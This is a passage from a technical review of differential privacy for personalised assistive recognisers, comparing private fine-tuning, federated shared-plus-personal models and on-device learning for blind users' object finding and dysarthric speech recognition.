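The multiplier is low for heads partly because their accuracy without privacy is lower, and so easier to match. On CIFAR-10 with five shots and no privacy, the transformer reached 74.8% with a trained head and 92.1% with FiLM adapters. Interpolating between the published averages suggests that both would need a similar number of shots to reach 92.1% at ε = 1, roughly 150 with a head and 165 with FiLM.

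To match a non-private model's accuracy, a private model needed about 30 times as many examples at ε = 1 and 6 times as many at ε = 8, and these multipliers were similar for easy and hard tasks. But matching a non-private model is of little use if that model is inaccurate. With ten pictures of each digit and no privacy, the FiLM model classified 31% of SVHN digits correctly. By interpolation, a private one would need over 300 pictures of each digit at ε = 1 to match that accuracy.

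The possible effect on a blind user can be illustrated with the four videos per object that Find My Things collects, assuming that each video counts as one shot and takes half a minute to film.

| Guarantee for each video | Videos per object | Videos for ten objects | Filming time for ten objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40 | 20 minutes |
| ε = 8 | 16 to 32 | 160 to 320 | 1.3 to 2.7 hours |
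| ε = 1 | 80 to 140 | 800 to 1,400 | 6.7 to 11.7 hours |

ORBIT's contributors, who were volunteers in a research project, filmed about 50 videos each on average. The real numbers could be lower than in the table, because a video holds more information than a single photograph, or higher, because blind users' videos are harder to recognise than the tidy pictures in CIFAR-10. Counting the 80 frames per object as 80 shots would appear to avoid the problem, but the privacy guarantee would then protect only single frames.

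The same multipliers, measured on photographs, may not hold for speech. If they do, the number of phrases needed at ε = 1 would rise from 50 to between 1,000 and 1,750. That range includes the 1,500 phrases that Project Euphonia once requested from each person, before it cut the number to 300.

### Why house numbers are so much harder

CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes, but they differ in how much the backbone already knows about them. Tobaben and colleagues express this as transfer difficulty, which they calculate from two models trained without privacy:

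transfer difficulty = 100 × (accuracy with all parameters trained − accuracy with only the head trained) / accuracy with all parameters trained.

The score is 1.0 for CIFAR-10, 7.8 for CIFAR-100 and 52.9 for SVHN. A low score means the backbone's features already separate the classes, so the private examples are needed only to match labels to groups of features. When the score is high, the backbone has to learn new features from the private examples, and noise disrupts that learning much more. With 100 shots and FiLM adapters, going from no privacy to ε = 1 lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 71 on SVHN.

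Low transfer difficulty does not help much if there are too few examples. Tobaben and colleagues also tested on VTAB-1k, a set of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 training images each. One task, identifying 102 kinds of flower, has a difficulty of only 0.2 but only about ten images per class. With the convolutional backbone and a trained head, accuracy on this task was 98.4% without privacy, 89.8% at ε = 8 and 11.3% at ε = 1. Classifying satellite images has a slightly higher difficulty, 1.7, but about 100 images for each of its ten classes, and accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 77.2% at ε = 1.

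It is hard to say where a blind person's belongings would fall on this scale. Mugs and keys are common in public photographs, which suggests an easy task, but the recogniser may have to tell one person's keys from their partner's, often in a blurred or badly framed picture. Most public labels are not that specific. A developer could measure the difficulty on volunteers' videos before deciding whether to try private training.

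Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, warn that progress on the usual tests, such as CIFAR-10, may not carry over to sensitive data, because CIFAR-10 images closely resemble the public photographs used for pretraining. They recommend also testing on chest X-rays and retinal scans. When choosing a retinal dataset, they rejected several with fewer than 100 images because they did not expect differential privacy to work well on so few. A user who records four videos of each of ten objects supplies only 40 examples, fewer than the 100 images those datasets fell short of.

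### Head, adapter or whole model

One comparison used a convolutional backbone on three VTAB-1k tasks, each with 1,000 training images. Without differential privacy, training the whole model gave the best average accuracy, followed by FiLM adapters and then the head alone. With differential privacy, training the whole model did worst.

| Task | What was trained | No differential privacy | ε = 8 |
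|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | Head | 84.4% | 73.4% |
| | Head and FiLM | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| | Everything | 83.0% | 24.7% |
| Flowers | Head | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| | Head and FiLM | 98.7% | 89.3% |
| | Everything | 95.8% | 69.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Head | 41.9% | 34.9% |
| | Head and FiLM | 56.6% | 38.6% |
| | Everything | 88.5% | 37.2% |

The clearest case is recognising house numbers (SVHN), where training the whole network without privacy gave more than twice the accuracy of training only the head. That advantage almost disappeared at ε = 8, and FiLM adapters lost most of theirs too. Over all 19 tasks with this backbone, FiLM beat the head by 7.8 percentage points without privacy, 1.1 at ε = 8 and 0.3 at ε = 1. Adapters helped more when the task was hard and there was plenty of data. With 500 shots of SVHN at ε = 8, the transformer reached 83.7% with FiLM and 46.3% with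 a head. For someone with a handful of videos, the head seems the better choice because it takes less compute to train and is about as accurate.

Full training was also erratic. On CIFAR-10 with ten shots and ε = 8, the convolutional network averaged 28% accuracy over three runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 36 points. With only the head trained, it averaged 65.5%, plus or minus 3 points. A user who got a bad run could not simply try again, because each additional run on the same videos weakens the privacy guarantee.

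An app like Find My Things could avoid repeated training steps by adding noise to its stored averages. Suppose it averages the features of each video, scales the result to length 1, and adds up the four results for an object. In the best case they all point the same way, and the sum has length 4. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 per video, the noise needed has a standard deviation of about 3.7 in any direction, almost as large as the sum itself. At ε = 8 it is about 0.6, so the object could still be distinguishable. Real objects share many features, so the actual margin is smaller, but the calculation suggests that this kind of recogniser could offer a weak per-video guarantee and probably not a strong one.

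### Speech

Private training can more than double a speech recogniser's errors even when there is plenty of data. In 2024, Liu and colleagues privately fine-tuned their 600-million-parameter recogniser on LibriSpeech, a public collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings, with ε = 10 for each utterance. Their best private model had a WER of 4.6% on the clearer test recordings and 8.1% on the harder ones, compared with 1.9% and 3.4% for full fine-tuning without privacy.

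The gap would have been wider without artificial speech. Before using the private recordings, the researchers trained the model on 20,000 artificial utterances, each made of seven common words chosen at random and read by one of four synthetic voices. This lowered the word error rate from 6.1% to 4.6% on the clearer recordings and from 9.1% to 8.1% on the harder ones. They took the word list from the harder test set, which may have slightly inflated the improvement.

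None of this speech was impaired, and the model was not personalised to one user. A dysarthric user might have only a few minutes of recordings to offset the noise, whereas Liu and colleagues had hundreds of hours. Ordinary synthetic voices would presumably also prepare a model less well for dysarthric speech than for audiobooks.

The results look much better for the classifiers that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) built to detect speech disorders. They trained on 1,979 of their 2,839 German speakers and tested on the rest. Each speaker was classified as having dysarthria, dysglossia (impaired speech from damage to the speech organs), a cleft lip and palate, or none of these. Average accuracy was 99.1% without differential privacy and 95.3% with it at ε = 7.51.

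This loss of 3.85 percentage points is an average over the four categories at the weakest privacy setting tested, although the paper describes it as the maximum. It means about five times as many mistakes. At ε = 0.87, accuracy for men with dysarthria fell from 98.6% to 82.6%. δ was 0.001, which is high for 1,979 speakers and weakens the privacy guarantee.

This classifier is a population model that learns what dysarthria sounds like from hundreds of people, who needn't include the patient it assesses. It can therefore be useful without depending much on any individual's data, whereas a recogniser fitted to one person's voice can't be. It also only chooses between four labels, which is much easier than transcribing speech. The good results support private training for shared models built from many disabled people's recordings, but provide little evidence about personal models.

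Even population models lose accuracy under differential privacy when the population is small. The same researchers trained a model to detect Parkinson's disease using recordings of 100 Spanish speakers, 80 of them for training. Accuracy was 81.8% without privacy and 69.5% at ε = 7.42. When they started from a model already trained on 360 hours of English speech from healthy people, accuracy rose to 78.8%, even at the stricter ε of 4.39. The exact size of this improvement is uncertain because the test set had only 20 people, each accounting for five percentage points.

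### Who bears the cost

Private training is likely to harm small groups most, because the noise is the same for everyone but a group with fewer examples contributes less to the sum of gradients. Clipping also limits unusual examples the most.

This can happen within one person's collection. Suppose a user films ten videos of their keys and two of their insulin pen. In the earlier calculation for 20 steps at ε = 1, the noise in any direction was about 75. The key videos could contribute up to 200 and the pen videos only 40. The model might then learn to recognise the keys but not the pen, although finding the wrong medicine would do more harm than losing the keys.

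Average accuracy can hide a model's failure on less common classes. One VTAB-1k task is to grade diabetic eye disease in retinal scans on a five-point scale. When Tobaben and colleagues trained the whole convolutional network on this task, accuracy was 76.0% without differential privacy and 73.6% with it. The private result was the same at every ε from 1 to 8 and did not vary between runs, most likely because the private models gave every scan the most common grade and detected none of the others.

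Evidence is mixed on whether differential privacy widens gaps between demographic groups. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it did, but also a study of chest X-rays that found no substantial increase in discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses. In their own German data, the gap between men and women stayed small at ε = 7.51, reaching at most 1.9 percentage points in any category, compared with 1.1 without differential privacy. At ε = 0.87, the gap for dysarthria grew to 6.5 points in favour of women.

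Differences by age were larger. The table compares the age groups that had enough speakers to test.

| Condition and age | Training speakers | No differential privacy | ε = 7.51 | ε = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft lip and palate, under 15 | 290 | 99.8% | 96.1% | 89.7% |
| Cleft lip and palate, 15 to 29 | 37 | 97.8% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Dysarthria, 30 to 49 | 38 | 99.5% | 92.9% | 72.7% |
| Dysarthria, 50 to 69 | 95 | 99.0% | 93.4% | 74.8% |
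| Dysarthria, 70 and over | 98 | 99.3% | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| Dysglossia, 30 to 49 | 58 | 99.1% | 93.2% | 83.8% |
| Dysglossia, 50 to 69 | 237 | 98.5% | 92.4% | 75.0% |
| Dysglossia, 70 and over | 78 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 80.5% |

At ε = 7.51, young people with a cleft lip and palate lost the most accuracy, about ten percentage points, while children with the same condition lost less than four. The training data included eight times as many children, which fits the idea that small groups lose the most accuracy. But the test group had only 21 young people, and their accuracy was slightly higher at some stricter privacy settings, so chance may account for part of the gap. Group size doesn't explain the other results well. For example, among people with dysglossia, the largest age group did worst at ε = 0.87.

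Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not test whether differential privacy reduces accuracy more for people with more severe impairments, the question that matters most for assistive recognisers. Their data hint faintly that it might. Speakers with a cleft lip and palate were the hardest to understand, with about 46% of their words recognised on average, compared with 65% to 69% for the other two conditions. Accuracy also fell slightly more for them at ε = 7.51, by about 5 percentage points compared with 3 to 4. However, most of them were children, and they did a different speaking test, so severity may not be the reason.

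The severity of a speech impairment is likely to matter more for a personal speech recogniser. In Tobin and Tomanek's study, severely impaired speakers usually needed to record far more phrases than mildly impaired ones. A method that multiplies the number of phrases needed would therefore add the most recording for the people who find it hardest.

### What lowers the cost

Not all reported improvements to private training carry over to other datasets or models. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) retested 11 image classification techniques, each originally reported to give the best results at the time. They reproduced all 11 results under the original conditions, but only seven techniques fully delivered the claimed improvement with other datasets or models.

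Private training adds another source of randomness, so accuracy depends partly on chance. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch 500 times at ε = 4, changing only the random numbers, and accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%. An improvement of one or two percentage points, measured over three runs, may therefore be due to chance. While testing someone else's method, they also set a new record of 97.34% for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, using the ordinary clipping they had included for comparison. They attribute the record to a powerful backbone and some adjusted settings.

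Two of the techniques that did not carry over well involved training fewer parameters. One trained only the first and last layers, and the other trained the head, the normalisation layers and 1% of the convolutional weights. On several new datasets, neither did better than training only the last layer. Choosing layers more carefully may help. A 2026 method by Sha and colleagues that does this raised average accuracy on language tasks by a little over two percentage points. They developed it because a substantial gap remained between private and ordinary fine-tuning, even with adapters such as LoRA.

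Data augmentation fared better. Training uses several altered copies of each image, such as cropped or mirrored versions, and averages their gradients before clipping, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. In Bao and Bindschaedler's tests on CIFAR-10, the benefit shrank as the guarantee got stronger. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.8% at ε = 8, from 52.8% to 56.1% at ε = 1, and hardly at all at ε = 0.1.

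Synthetic images showed the opposite pattern. Bao and Bindschaedler tested a technique that mixes private pictures with pictures from a public image generator. They used CLIP, a backbone pretrained on images and their captions, to identify cat and dog breeds. Compared with augmentation alone, the technique raised accuracy from 72.2% to 83.2% at ε = 1, but only from 88.2% to 89.4% at ε = 8. A plausible reason is that augmentation only makes better use of the private examples, which the noise obscures, while the generator adds outside knowledge. That knowledge covers Siamese cats but not a particular user's front door, so the technique may help less with personal objects.

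Public data can also show which directions in the model are worth training. Sivangi, Henderson and Deligianni (2025), in *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation*, trained a model to locate people's joints in pictures, a task closely related to recognising gestures. They used public images to find the most useful directions for the gradient and discarded the noise in all the others. They also split each private picture into a sensitive part and a part they treated as public, and added noise only to what the model learned from the sensitive part. At ε = 0.8, the model located 82.6% of joints to within half a head's length, which recovered 73% of the accuracy that ordinary private training had lost. The guarantee is weaker than usual because it does not protect anything visible in the public part. It would be difficult to decide which parts of a video from someone's home are harmless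 enough to treat as public.

Another option is to use no private examples. Large models such as CLIP can recognise many things from a written description alone, which is called zero-shot classification. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend comparing private models with zero-shot ones, which have ε = 0 because they never use the private data. Without this comparison, a developer might give up some of users' privacy for a model that performs worse than one with no personal training. Zero-shot recognition could already find "a white cane" for many users, but it can't distinguish a user's cane from a similar one.

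The best-supported way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to start from a backbone trained on the right kind of data. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers from several starting points on five collections totalling 591,884 images. They measured the chance that a model gives a higher score to an X-ray with a given finding than to one without it, where 50% is guessing. The table averages the results over the five collections.

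| Backbone pretrained on | Loss when going from no privacy to ε ≤ 1 | Result at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 17.8 points | 66.8% |
| Unlabelled everyday photographs (DINOv3) | 12.5 points | 73.2% |
| Chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 7.3 points | 77.2% |
| Chest X-rays, without differential privacy | 5.1 points | 82.1% |

Without differential privacy, the backbone pretrained on X-rays led the one pretrained on ImageNet by only 2.6 points. At ε ≤ 1 the lead was 15.3 points, and on the smallest collection, with 12,000 training images, it was 31 points. A developer who compares backbones only in ordinary training could therefore greatly underestimate how much specialised pretraining helps in private training.

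For assistive recognisers, the equivalent would be a backbone trained on blind people's videos or a speech model trained on disordered speech. The people who supplied that data need protection too, and the third row of the table suggests that protecting them would not reduce accuracy too much. A backbone trained on X-rays with differential privacy still did better at ε ≤ 1 than either backbone trained on everyday photographs. But all five collections had at least 12,000 training images, so the experiment does not show how much a better backbone would help somebody with 40 videos.

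## Sharing a private common model and keeping the personal part on the device

A recogniser can learn one person's belongings or voice and still offer user-level privacy if its developer splits it into a shared part and a small personal part. Many users jointly train the shared part with user-level differential privacy, and each user then fits the personal part, which never leaves their device. This avoids the limit on how accurate a private personal model can be, because the guarantee covers only the shared part, which doesn't have to learn what any one person's keys look like.

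### What the guarantee covers

In *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022) use the billboard model to guarantee users joint differential privacy. In this arrangement, users share a private common model and keep the personal part on their own devices.

Let *M*₋ᵢ(*D*) be everything that users other than *i* end up with, including their personal models. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in user *i*'s data, and any set *T* of outcomes,

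Pr[*M*₋ᵢ(*D*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*₋ᵢ(*D*′) ∈ *T*] + δ.

The only change from the ordinary definition is that user *i*'s own model doesn't count as an output. Suppose Anna and 9,999 other people train the shared part of an object recogniser. Even if the other 9,999 pooled their data and personal models, the guarantee would limit what they could learn about Anna's videos. It doesn't cover what somebody could learn from Anna's own model, so she has to keep that model private.

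The personal part needs no noise because post-processing preserves differential privacy. Everybody else's personal model depends on the published shared part, which already has the guarantee, and on their own data, which doesn't change when Anna's does, so fitting those models can't reveal anything more about her than the shared part does. Anna's own model depends heavily on her videos, but only she has it.

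Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy*, train the shared and personal parts together and add noise only to the shared parameters. The personal part can therefore be as large as the user's data will support without requiring more noise. Google proposes the same split in a design document for its On-Device Personalization system, in which each user's own parameters stay on the phone without noise and the developer receives only differentially private results.

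### Training the shared part with Private FedRep

*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) gives a method called Private FedRep and proves how accurate it is. The paper assumes that each example is a list *x* of *d* features. A shared matrix *U* reduces the list to *k* numbers, and user *i*'s *k* personal weights *v*ᵢ turn those numbers into a prediction, ⟨*x*, *Uv*ᵢ⟩. If a public backbone produces 768 features and *k* is 10, the shared part has 7,680 parameters and each user's personal part has 10.

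Each device sets aside half of its examples for the end. Training then goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current *U* to every user.
2. Each device draws two separate batches from the first half of its data. It holds *U* fixed and finds the *v*ᵢ that best fits the first batch.
3. The device uses the second batch to calculate its gradient for *U*, sends that to the server and keeps *v*ᵢ.
4. The server shortens any gradient longer than a limit ψ, averages the gradients of all *n* users, adds Gaussian noise and updates *U*. It then adjusts the columns of *U* so that they have length one and stay at right angles to each other.
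5. After *T* rounds, the server publishes the final *U*. Each device fits a new *v*ᵢ to the examples it had set aside, and this final fit never leaves the device.

One user can move the average gradient by at most ψ/*n*, so the noise needed for a given guarantee shrinks as more users join. Its standard deviation is proportional to

ψ · √(*T* · log(1/δ)) / (*n*ε).

Using separate batches in the second and third steps lets Snedeker and colleagues prove a tighter limit on gradient length, so ψ is smaller and less noise is needed. But separate batches also use up examples. With 40 videos and 20 rounds, the theory allows only one video per batch, which is far too few to fit ten weights. A user with so little data could take part in only one or two rounds, or would have to reuse videos in a way the proof doesn't cover.

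The method also requires users to trust the server, which receives each gradient before clipping it. Cryptography can reduce the need for this trust, as can hardware that hides a computation from the people running it.

Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how varied the users are, the extra error compared with the best possible model is at most about

*d*²*k*/(*n*²ε²) + *d*/(*nm*) + *k*/*m*,

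where *m* is the number of examples per user. The first term is the price of privacy, and it falls with the square of the number of users. The second is the error from learning the shared matrix from limited data, and it falls with the total number of examples. The third is the error in the personal weights. Only more examples from the same user can reduce it, however many other people take part.

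This table shows the formula's values for 768 features, *k* = 10, 40 examples per user and ε = 1. The user counts in the last two rows match those of Project Euphonia and ORBIT.

| Users | Privacy error | Error in the shared part | Error in the personal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 | 0.25 |
| 20,000 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 77 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

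These figures show how quickly the error added by privacy falls as the number of users grows. With a million users, it is negligible next to the error from having only 40 examples from each user. The two errors are equal at about 5,000 users, and with 77 users privacy makes the shared part useless. The figures don't predict a recogniser's error rate, because they leave out constants that could be large.

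A person who joins later can download *U* and fit their own weights to it. Snedeker and colleagues prove that the same error formula applies, with the newcomer's number of examples in the last term, as long as the newcomer's task suits the same shared matrix. The newcomer gives up no privacy, because the server never uses their data.

The proof covers only linear models that predict a number, and it assumes that the features are uncorrelated and equally spread out. Snedeker and colleagues tested the method on artificial data from 20,000 simulated users with ten examples each. They also prove a result for sorting examples into two classes, which is closer to recognising objects. In that result, the privacy error doesn't depend on the number of features, but it falls more slowly, in proportion to *n* rather than *n*². The method also has to choose from an enormous list of candidate matrices,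 so the result shows what is possible but doesn't give a practical way to achieve it.

### How much to learn together

Private FedRep fixes in advance which parameters are shared, whereas Bietti and colleagues let the balance between shared and personal learning vary. Each device's model uses the sum of a shared list of weights *w* and a personal list θᵢ, so the same change to the model can be made in either list. In each round, a device updates θᵢ without noise and sends a clipped gradient for *w* to the server, which averages the gradients and adds noise. A setting α controls how fast the shared weights learn compared with the personal ones, from entirely local learning at α = 0 to entirely shared learning at very high values.

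In their error bound, the cost of privacy depends on the number of users but not on how many examples each user has. Local learning has no privacy cost, and its error falls as the user collects more examples. At some point, a user therefore has enough data to do better alone. In the simplest case, where everybody needs the same model, Bietti and colleagues put that point at roughly

*N*(*N* − 1)σ²ε² / (*d* · *G*² · log(1/δ)) examples per user,

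where *N* is the number of users, *d* the number of shared parameters, *G* the greatest length of a gradient and σ² a measure of how much gradients vary between examples.

If σ equals *G*, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and the shared part has 7,690 parameters, like the ten-object head used earlier, local learning overtakes private shared training at about 4,500 examples per user in a group of 20,000, about 45 in a group of 2,000, and less than one in a group of 77. So in a group the size of ORBIT's, nobody would gain from private shared training even though everybody needs the same model, which is the case where sharing should help most. When users differ, local learning should win with even fewer examples. The formula leaves out constants and one of the error terms, but its result is consistent with the calculation for Private FedRep, in which sharing also starts to beat local learning somewhere in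 the thousands of users.

Bietti and colleagues trained models to predict the topic tags of questions on Stack Overflow, a programming website, using 500 users with about 300 to 500 questions each. A mixture of shared and personal learning was most accurate without noise, but mostly personal learning was best when there was enough noise for a reasonable privacy guarantee.

The exception was recognising handwritten digits from 1,000 people with about 100 images each. Purely local learning did badly, probably because people's digits have much in common. It did worst when only shared training could improve the model's backbone, because the local version's features stayed random. A teachable recogniser normally avoids the worst of this problem by starting from a backbone trained on public photographs. A speech recogniser for severely dysarthric users may still face it, because little public speech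 resembles theirs.

### Sending each user something different

A server can also achieve joint differential privacy while sending each user a different model, visible only to them. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can take far less data than publishing one result for everybody.

Their proof uses a deliberately simple problem. Each of *t* people holds data about *d* quantities but wants to know the average of only one of them. A server that answers each person separately has to protect only *t* answers. A billboard has to carry a usable estimate of nearly all *d* quantities, since it can't depend on which one each person wants, and protecting more numbers takes more noise. The squared errors, without constants, are

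separate answers: 1/(ε²*t*) + 1/*t*

billboard: *d*/(ε²*t*²) + 1/*t*.

With 1,000 people, 100,000 quantities and ε = 1, the privacy error is 0.001 for separate answers and 0.1 for the billboard. The error for separate answers would fall to 0.000001 if an attacker could see only one other person's answer instead of everybody's. Assuming this is risky for a public app, because an attacker can open many accounts.

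It is unclear how much an assistive recogniser could gain from separate models, because real tasks overlap more than the ones in this proof. A vendor that used separate models would also give up the billboard's usefulness to new users, which an app needs if it hopes to attract them. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that a billboard good enough for its contributors also works for new people with similar tasks.

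### Measurements on photographs and speech

Two large experiments show what it costs to train the shared part with user-level privacy. Neither added a personal part.

Tobaben and colleagues used FLAIR, a collection of about 400,000 photographs from around 50,000 users, of whom 41,131 were in the training set. The model had to list what each photograph showed. The score was macro average precision, which measures how well the model ranks photographs that contain a given thing above those that don't, averaged over labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. At ε = 2, the best earlier result was 44.3%, from a small convolutional network with every parameter trained. Training only a head and FiLM adapters in the same network raised this to 51.9%. It also cut the parameters each device exchanged with the server per round from over 11 million to about 17,000.

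A vision transformer reached 59% with the same guarantee, compared with 74.7% without differential privacy. Training only the head worked slightly better than FiLM for this larger backbone, and differential privacy reduced its score the least, by around 10% of its value. The results are encouraging for a shared part that recognises ordinary categories, since ε = 2 covers everything a user contributed and the average user had only about eight photographs. However, the gap was still almost 16 points with more than 40,000 people taking part.

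Speech recognition requires data from many more people. In an Apple study, Pelikan and colleagues started with a model trained on 100 hours of audiobooks. Its word error rate was 61.2% on Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. They then trained all of its roughly 250 million parameters by simulated federated learning on 34,753 Common Voice speakers. The error rate fell to 19.1% without noise and to 20.4% with noise and per-layer clipping. With the same noise and a single clipping limit for the whole model, it was 31.1%.

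Pelikan and colleagues report that accuracy worsens by 1.3 percentage points, the difference between 19.1% and 20.4%, for ε = 7.2. But the model they trained had an ε of about 120 million, which protects nobody. They calculated the 7.2 figure for a larger training run with about 70 million users, of whom some 200,000 would take part in each round instead of 1,024. With 200 times as many people in the average, the total noise can be 200 times as large without making the average any noisier. Each person's contribution is no larger than before, so the noise hides it far better. The calculation assumes that training would otherwise go just as it did in the small experiment.

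With more noise, the error rate was 23.7%, and the calculation gives ε = 4.5 for about 7 million users. The claim that several million people are enough is based on this second result.

### Keyboards already in use

Google has run such training on real devices for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 models that Google trained to predict or correct words. According to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), every Gboard language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee by July 2025.

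The usual privacy calculation requires the server to choose participants at random. This is easy in a simulation, but a real phone can take part only while it is charging and on a suitable network. Gboard therefore uses DP-FTRL, whose privacy guarantee depends on how many times each phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. A timer on each phone stops it from taking part again too soon.

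The table shows four of the models that re-rank candidate words as people type. Each used 6,500 phones per round and the same noise multiplier, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Language and country | Estimated phones | Rounds of training | Most times one phone took part | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, Russia | 6.6 million | 870 | 3 | 5.13 |
| French, France | 2.8 million | 1,300 | 4 | 7.31 |
| German, Germany | 3.2 million | 1,170 | 5 | 9.01 |
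| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 430 | 7 | 9.56 |

Portugal had the fewest phones and the weakest guarantee, even though its model trained for the fewest rounds, because the same phones had to take part repeatedly. Spacing out each phone's turns also matters, and it gave the French model a stronger guarantee than the German one. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 across more than 30 Gboard models.

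These models are also small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters compared with 250 million in Apple's speech study. The guarantee mainly protects users against people outside Google. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a company white paper, explains that some engineers can see the model after each round, and that the company places its strongest protection on models that go back to users' phones. It uses this to justify user-level differential privacy for the published models. For two models, Xu and colleagues added secure aggregation, in which each phone clips its own update and cryptography lets the server see only the sum of the updates. This made training noticeably slower.

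Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard uses a private shared model alongside a personal one. In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the shared language model on typing data from up to 6.8 million users, with an initial target of ε = 14. The new model was better than the old one in offline tests but made little difference to typing errors in a live trial. Abouelenin and colleagues attribute this to the part of the keyboard that learns each user's vocabulary, which after a while outweighed the improvement in the shared model. New users benefited somewhat. The shared part of an assistive recogniser might likewise matter most in the first days, when the user has recorded very little.

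### Groups too small to hide in

Disabled people who need a specialised recogniser may be too few for this design to give them a strong privacy guarantee. With 800,000 phones in Portugal, Gboard's guarantee was among its weaker ones, and Apple's experiment gave no meaningful guarantee with a group many times the size of Project Euphonia's.

Adding millions of users without impairments would improve the privacy guarantee but not necessarily the recogniser. If 2,000 dysarthric speakers joined the 7 million users in Apple's smaller scenario, they would make up about 0.03% of the average, and the shared part of the model would learn almost entirely from the other users' data.

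Sharing a smaller part of the model is more promising because it needs less noise. At the same noise multiplier, the noise vector for 250 million parameters is about 180 times as long as the one for 7,680. A vendor could start from a public speech model and let dysarthric users jointly train only a small adapter. It could also accept a weaker privacy guarantee. In the Private FedRep formula, raising ε from 1 to 8 divides the privacy error by 64. For 2,000 users, this reduces it from 1.5 to 0.02, well below the error in the personal part, but for 77 users it would still be about 16. By this rough measure, a small shared part might be feasible at ε = 8 for a group the size of Euphonia's, but not for one the size of ORBIT's.

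Developers could also work through clinics or charities that already hold recordings from many people. *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* (Liu and Smith, 2023) studies federated learning between 2 and 100 institutions, such as hospitals. Hiding a whole institution makes little sense there, so each one adds noise during its own training to protect the individual records it holds. Averaging the institutions' models then cancels out some of the noise.

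Liu and Smith found that it worked best for each institution to keep its own model *w*, with a penalty of (λ/2)·‖*w* − w̄‖² pulling it towards the average of all the models, w̄. With λ = 0 each institution trains alone, and with a large λ the models become nearly identical. An intermediate value worked better than either extreme at the same level of privacy. Fine-tuning the average model separately at each institution often helped less than expected, because the extra training added noise that no averaging removed.

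For speech, each clinic would have to protect all of a patient's data together, not just each recording. A clinic with 20 patients would still need to add a lot of noise. The patients would also have to trust the clinic with their recordings, but they could then download the shared model and personalise it on their own phones without adding noise.

So far, federated research on dysarthric speech has relied on keeping the audio local. The 2026 system of Zhong and colleagues has no differential privacy guarantee and, unlike the billboard model, sends even the speaker-specific parts to the server. The server measures how similar the speakers are and gives each one a blend of everyone's speaker-specific parts, weighted towards similar speakers. One version also sends the server a numerical summary of each person's speech, calculated from a random 20% of their recordings to improve privacy. This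 sampling sets no limit on what the server can infer from the summary, and model updates alone can be enough to identify a speaker.

The blending reduced the word error rate from 71.5% to 69.0% for the speakers who were hardest to understand, while the rate for those who were easy to understand stayed at about 6.2%. A billboard design would lose this benefit because each person's personal part would stay on their own device. Adding user-level noise to the existing system would be unlikely to work either, because the noise would have to hide any one speaker's contribution, and each of the 16 speakers makes up about a sixteenth of the average.

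### Keeping everything on the device

The simplest alternative is for each user to personalise a public model alone, as Find My Things does. The vendor and other users receive nothing that depends on the user's examples, so this approach doesn't need noise, a trusted server or millions of participants. Its protection doesn't weaken when the user adds objects or retrains the model, whereas repeated contributions to a shared model use up more of the privacy budget. Neither this approach nor the billboard model addresses theft of the phone.

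The user gives up help from people like them, such as the shared seed model that provided most of the improvement in Tomanek and colleagues' simulation. A user who starts from a general model has to get that improvement from their own recordings, which is hardest for people who tire quickly when speaking. Local learning also doesn't help other users, so if a recogniser often confuses two kinds of medicine packaging, each person has to correct it separately.

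For finding objects, local personalisation looks like the better choice for now. Public backbones already provide useful features, a few videos are enough to train a simple head, and too few blind people contribute data to train much of a shared model privately. The case for a shared model is stronger in speech recognition, where general models fail for many of the people who most need them, but strong user-level privacy is also harder to achieve there.

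Some people may be willing to contribute data to a shared model, with or without a formal privacy guarantee, and others can download the model and personalise it without sending anything back. Those who only download it get the same shared part as the contributors and take on none of the risk, but it will work well for them only if enough people with similar voices or needs contribute.

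## What stays exposed outside the guarantee

A shared model may reveal something about the people who contributed data to it, and about people who only download it, even if the developer carried out every step of private training correctly. Differential privacy doesn't cover what the model has learned about people in general, or what an app collects, stores and announces after training.

### What a population model reveals about everyone

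Suppose an employer runs a job applicant's voicemail through a model that detects Parkinson's disease, like the one that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained with differential privacy on Spanish speakers. The model flags 95% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, and 1% of applicants have it. A flag then multiplies the applicant's odds of having the disease by 0.95/0.05 = 19, from 1:99 to 19:99, which is a probability of about 16%. A guarantee of ε = 1 does not reduce this factor, and the applicant may never have contributed a recording to the training data.

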